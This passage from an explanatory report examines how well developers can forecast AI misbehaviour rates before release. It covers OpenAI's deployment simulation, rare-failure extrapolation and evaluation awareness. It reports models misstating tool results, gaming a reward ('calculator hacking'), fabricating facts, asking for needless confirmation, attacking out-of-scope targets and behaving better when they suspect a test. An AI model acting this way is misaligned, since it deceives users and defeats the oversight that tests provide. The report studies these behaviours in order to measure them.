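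*California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes the proposal most likely to have helped, which is independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under it, an outside tester could have examined the prototype in May or June. The panel also suggested that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own. A METR staff member had told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, made this request after the attack.

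These are still proposals, and legislators can't introduce new bills until 7 December. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting for evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. It recommends using SB 53 to gather that evidence and says California will need to ensure that government learns enough about serious incidents.

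None of these rules would have lengthened the warning for the other two incidents. Fake citations and a flattering chatbot fall well short of the catastrophic risks that the American laws address.

### What three incidents can't show

All three incidents were already well known, and for two of them the company involved published unusually detailed accounts. Most incidents have no published record of what staff saw beforehand, so the internal row of the table can't be extended to them.

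The table also leaves out warnings that no incident has yet followed, which makes the typical wait look shorter than it is. For example, Anthropic's blackmail study of June 2025 still had no clear match in November 2026, 17 months later. If a match comes in 2028, the interval will be longer than any in the table except the ten years for reward hacking.

The short interval between the last outside warning and the incident may be partly due to chance. If outside testers publish a worrying result about some model once a month on average, at random times, the latest result before any given date will be 15 days old or less about 39% of the time, even if it is unrelated to what happens next. METR's report described the relevant behaviour in one of the models involved, which matters more than its date.

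## How accurately can misbehaviour rates be predicted before release?

Most of the warnings that outsiders received came on the day of a release or within a few weeks of an incident. The developer has the model before anyone else, so it can try to forecast how often the model will misbehave while it can still hold the model back. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a forecasting method and scored its results. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers faults that occur at least once in about 200,000 messages. Anthropic's method covers faults so rare that a test of ordinary size would probably find none.

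### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that users had already had with one model and measured how the next model would have replied. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations and keep each conversation only up to that message.
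2. The unreleased model writes the next answer, using software as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. Another model grades every answer for each listed kind of misbehaviour, following instructions that the researchers then leave unchanged. The share of bad answers is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader marks a sample of the new model's real answers, and the researchers compare the two rates.

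For example, a user asks ChatGPT to compare two phone contracts, then asks which is cheaper over two years. The researchers keep both questions and the first answer, discard the old model's second answer, and have the new model write a replacement. In early experiments, they gained little by simulating several answers in a row.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

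Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release, then improved their software and registered new ones on 20 April. They scored the April forecasts, which they registered after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at GPT-5.4's real misbehaviour rates.

### How the forecasts scored

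The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts: the previous-rate baseline and one from the difficult-prompt tests in OpenAI's system cards. Those tests consist of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved.

The simulation was better than the difficult prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The two can be compared in 27 cases, covering nine kinds of disallowed content over three changes of model. In 13 of those, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was right for 84% of changes of at least this size.

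The two methods differed in only five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of those cases concerned extremism, where no model had given a bad answer to the difficult prompts, so those prompts gave no indication of whether the rate would rise or fall.

The 92% also depends on knowing which rates changed by at least 1.5 times, and nobody can know that before release. A developer therefore needs to know how often a predicted change comes true. In the paper's table of 27 cases, the simulation predicted a change of 1.5 times or more in 12. The direction was right in ten of these, and the real change was that large in seven. Across all 27 cases, predictions from the simulation had the right direction in 20, and predictions from the difficult prompts had it in 16.

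Forecasting the rate itself was harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast is about 7 or 15. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some behaviours are always common and others always rare, so even a naive forecast will correlate well. The figures published for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous-rate baseline, with a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for both.

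The two forecasts are wrong in different places. The table shows bad answers per 100,000 for seven of the 20 behaviours. Its first column of figures is also the previous-rate forecast.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools (misstating or inventing their results) | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
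| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was closer on the first three rows, and the old rate was closer on the last four. Emotional reliance matters most for the harms alleged against ChatGPT. Its rate rose about 2.5 times, but the simulation had forecast a slight fall.

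To compare the forecasts overall, Williams and colleagues used a score called the negative log-likelihood. If *K* of *N* real answers are bad, a forecast rate *p* scores

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower score means the observed count was less surprising under the forecast. On this score, the simulation did not beat the previous-rate baseline (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence that it had). It was closer on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the other nine. Common behaviours count most in the score, so the result depended largely on the simulation doing much better than the baseline on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

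The simulation first appeared to beat the baseline (p = 0.20), but Williams and colleagues had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look worse than it was. The simulation did beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.047). However, they had also corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, and they do not treat the result as confirmatory. The forecasts registered before GPT-5.4 came out did not convincingly beat either alternative (p = 0.64 and 0.13).

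A developer whose new model resembles the old one could therefore use the old model's rate instead of running the simulation. The simulation is worth running when a behaviour changes sharply, as lying about tools did, where the old rate was less than a third of the new model's actual rate.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, which OpenAI classes as reward hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a calculation but behaves as though it had run a search. A user who asks for 17% of 2,340 may think the model looked something up. This misrepresentation does little harm.

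The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI knows of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT over these releases. Williams and colleagues showed in retrospect that the automated audit would have found it before release. This is one success with a fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how well the audit finds rarer ones.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was far less accurate. The simulation predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The simulation had predicted a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled.

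To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations a second time. The model and the conversations were the same, so any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation's software. That gap explained most of the error on calculator hacking and most of the other large errors. With perfect software, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating the simulated answers through a different system from the one that serves real users. They have since changed this.

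In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI repeated this check on disallowed content with GPT-5.5 and found a median gap of 1.2 times. But the check can't show how much less accurate a forecast becomes when a new model's users ask different things. According to the card, OpenAI could not fairly score its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the software too much in the meantime. As of July 2026, GPT-5.4 was therefore the only release for which OpenAI had committed to forecasts without seeing the outcome and then scored them.

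In the same card, OpenAI also forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. It expected 40% more disallowed sexual content, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and roughly 40% fewer bad answers on mental health. Only these two changes passed its statistical test, which was lenient, with a 10% chance of a false positive in each category. If OpenAI tested ten categories, about one would be expected to pass by chance even if nothing had changed.

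### Agents that use tools

Simulating an agent is harder than simulating a chat. An agent may call hundreds of tools in one job, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the job ran. If OpenAI tested an unreleased model on live systems instead, the model could cause the kind of harm OpenAI was trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second model generate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had worked with Codex, its coding agent. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. Another model then compared real and simulated sessions and picked the one it thought was real. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the second model lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had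 them, about what guessing would produce.

The simulated misbehaviour rates for GPT-5.4 in these sessions were also close to the real ones. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned in most categories, but the paper does not give GPT-5.5's real rates. The evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol is better, because OpenAI's simulation and its monitoring of real internal use showed similar rises in severe actions.

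OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's simulated hacking tasks, however, Astra attacked out-of-scope suppliers far more often than Sol. Both findings may be correct, because few of OpenAI's staff would set tasks like AISI's in a normal week, and a simulation can forecast behaviour only in the kind of work its sessions came from.

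### When the rate moves within one release

Williams and colleagues also tracked each behaviour week by week while a single model was in service. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more within one release than between one release and the next. The difference between releases exceeded the variation within them only for the largest changes, roughly the top quarter. OpenAI also changed the models' instructions and made other adjustments during those months, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the variation came from users.

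Some of the week-to-week variation must be chance. The sample for GPT-5.2 had about 200,000 conversations over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. A behaviour that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 conversations would turn up once or twice in a typical week, so a week with three cases would look like a doubling. At 250 per 100,000, the weekly count would be nearly 70, and chance would move it by only about 12%.

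A trend based on one measurement per model is less reliable if rates drift while a model is in service. Suppose two successive models behave identically, and the rate of some behaviour rises from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000 during each one's time in service, for reasons unrelated to the model. A developer that measures the old model in its last week and the new one in its first will report that the rate has halved. If it measures the old model early and the new one late, it will report that the rate has doubled.

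A reader can guard against this only if the developer publishes the range for each model, which system cards seldom include. Fixed tests avoid the problem because every model answers the same prompts, but they can't detect the drift either. A model could pass the same test in January and June even if its rate of bad answers in use had doubled because people had begun to use it differently.

The drift also affects forecasts. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use. They now think using only the most recent conversations might have reduced the error.

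### Tests that models recognise

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a second reason why a test can mislead. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or from real use. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests, 5.1% of those from simulated conversations and 5.4% of those from real use.

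The signs that a conversation was a test were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution". Many of the real conversations that the model mislabelled as tests involved people trying out its abilities or asking for help with homework.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched its written reasoning. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 stated that its alignment was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real use. It reasoned about how it might be monitored or graded, which researchers call metagaming, in 62% to 76% of the test samples, compared with 0.12% in real use. On all three measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

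A published misbehaviour rate could be much too low if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 1% when it does. If it recognises 99% of test prompts, the developer will measure a rate of about 1.1%. If it suspects a test in 5% of real conversations, the rate in use will be about 9.6%, nearly nine times as high.

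Nobody has measured how much test awareness actually changes behaviour across models, but *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were being tested, and much of what they did was an attempt to satisfy the test's scorer.

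The latest models do not show a steady trend in how often they mention alignment testing. Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16% of samples, down from 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The rate rose again with GPT-6 Astra, and Transformer reports that Apollo thought this made its tests of the model much less informative. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so its true rate may be higher than the measured one.

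Models are writing down less of their reasoning, which is a problem for deployment simulation too. The grader counts a fabricated fact only when the model's written reasoning indicates that the claim is false. If this continues, the measured rate of fabrication will fall even if models fabricate just as much. Tomek Korbak, one of the simulation study's main contributors, told Transformer that he was "deeply worried" by how much harder this reasoning was becoming to monitor.

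### Public conversations instead of private ones

Only OpenAI can replay OpenAI's private conversations. To see whether outsiders could use the method, Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 in the WildChat collection. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models would do better on a behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

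Sheahan and Carroll (2026) studied five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* About 95% of their WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to separate common faults from rare ones, but not to tell whether a fault has become twice as common. But GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often when given the old WildChat conversations as it had in real use, so an outsider with this data might have found that behaviour.

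Outsiders also can't read the models' full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0 times, though forecasts of concealed uncertainty became much worse. The method was weakest on six behaviours involving work by agents. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times as large as those on other behaviours, which is hard to reconcile with their average of 3.6. The method probably did worse on the agent behaviours because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and WildChat contains almost no work by agents.

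They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. An OpenAI model judged the answers and may have been biased towards other OpenAI models. The ranking barely changed when the researchers used a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A simulation with no bad answers does not show that the new model never gives one. If each answer has an independent chance *p* of being bad, the chance that *n* answers are all good is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time is the solution of

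(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If a test of 100,000 answers finds no bad ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000. A service that gives a billion answers a day could then produce up to about 30,000 bad answers each day. Testing ten times as many answers lowers the limit only tenfold.

The audit behind OpenAI's claim that it found no new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 could rule out only kinds that occur more than about once in 35,000 answers. Williams and colleagues based this limit on about 700,000 conversations, assuming that the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times and allowing for up to ten unknown kinds.

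A simulation run before release usually produces fewer answers than the released service will. A failure that occurs once in 10 million answers would happen about 100 times a day in a service that gives a billion answers a day, but a simulation of a million answers would have only about a 10% chance of containing that failure.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a model's answer to it will be bad. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, but an ordinary test usually draws one answer per prompt and records whether it was bad. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 will almost certainly look safe after one answer. Drawing many answers shows that it is riskier than a prompt with a probability of 1 in a million.

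The risk in a large service comes mostly from the few worst prompts, and the method estimates how bad the worst will be when there are many more of them. The researchers convert each prompt's probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

They take the ten prompts with the highest scores and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such prompts are. If ψ(*n*) is the score that one prompt in *n* reaches, the points should fall on a straight line:

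ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ(*n*) + *b*, so ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

The researchers get *a* and *b* from the test, then put in a much larger *n*. (The paper's final formula has the opposite sign in front of *b*, which doesn't follow from the line before it.) They expect a straight line because the largest values in big samples tend towards one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line here. They assume the Gumbel pattern and check whether it fits.

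Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Written as powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of its size, from 4 to 3, while the number of prompts grew tenfold. The straight line means that it will shrink to three-quarters again with each further tenfold increase:

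| Number of prompts | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

A conventional test of those 1,000 prompts would probably find no bad answers. The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce a bad answer about 2% of the time. Someone who sent that prompt 50 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

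Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude trained without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers used small batches of these prompts to forecast the result for the worst prompt in much larger batches. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the same figure.

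Across all the batch sizes tested, 72% of the new method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method, and underestimates are the worse mistake for safety.

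For most of these forecasts, the researchers calculated the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This takes less work than drawing thousands of answers, but it misses every other way of wording the same information. In a smaller experiment with real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

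They also tested how the model's instructions affected its answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They note that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

In all these experiments, the larger "deployment" was a bigger batch of prompts from the same source, at most 1,000 times the size of the test. The results show that the method can extrapolate from a small number of prompts to a large one, but not that it can predict what happens when real users send different kinds of prompts, or that the trend stays linear up to a billion prompts.

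*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* estimates how often a model produces a rare output, comparing searches for inputs that trigger it with extrapolation from the model's internal calculations. The comparison used only small models and artificial inputs. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the riskiest conversations in a simulation, then correcting for the oversampling.

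### What the forecasts leave out

Neither method would have covered most of the incidents described so far. The forecasts that OpenAI scored covered only ChatGPT conversations and excluded Codex, business accounts and companies that use its models through their own software. The separate Codex simulation covered only OpenAI's own staff, so an agent like the one that deleted Lemkin's database would have been outside both samples. Grok's antisemitic posts followed instructions that xAI added after release. Earlier conversations also can't include tools that did not exist yet. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how the method would cope with a sudden change in what models can do.

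The April 2025 update to GPT-4o seems a better match, because it changed the model behind ordinary chats. Replaying old conversations might well have shown that the new version flattered people more. But sycophancy is not among the 20 behaviours on OpenAI's list. The nearest are emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions, so the forecast would have depended on the automated audit detecting a new behaviour.

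The grader would also miss most fabricated court citations, because it counts a fabricated fact only when the model's reasoning indicates that it is false.

OpenAI tested its method on its own models, with one of its models as the grader, and there appears to be no independent replication. An outside group could repeat the WildChat part, but it would need OpenAI's private data to check whether the forecasts came true. Williams and colleagues did publish their unfavourable results, including errors they found in their own analysis, but these have received less attention than the favourable ones. OpenAI's announcement mentions the previous-rate baseline only for behaviours that changed by at least 1.5 times, where the simulation did better. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% and 54% figures but does not mention that baseline.

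Even an accurate forecast would predict only the model's answers, not their effects on users. For GPT-5.4, the grader judged that 32.1 in every 100,000 answers encouraged unhealthy dependence. The study did not follow the people who received those answers, so it cannot show how many, if any, were harmed.
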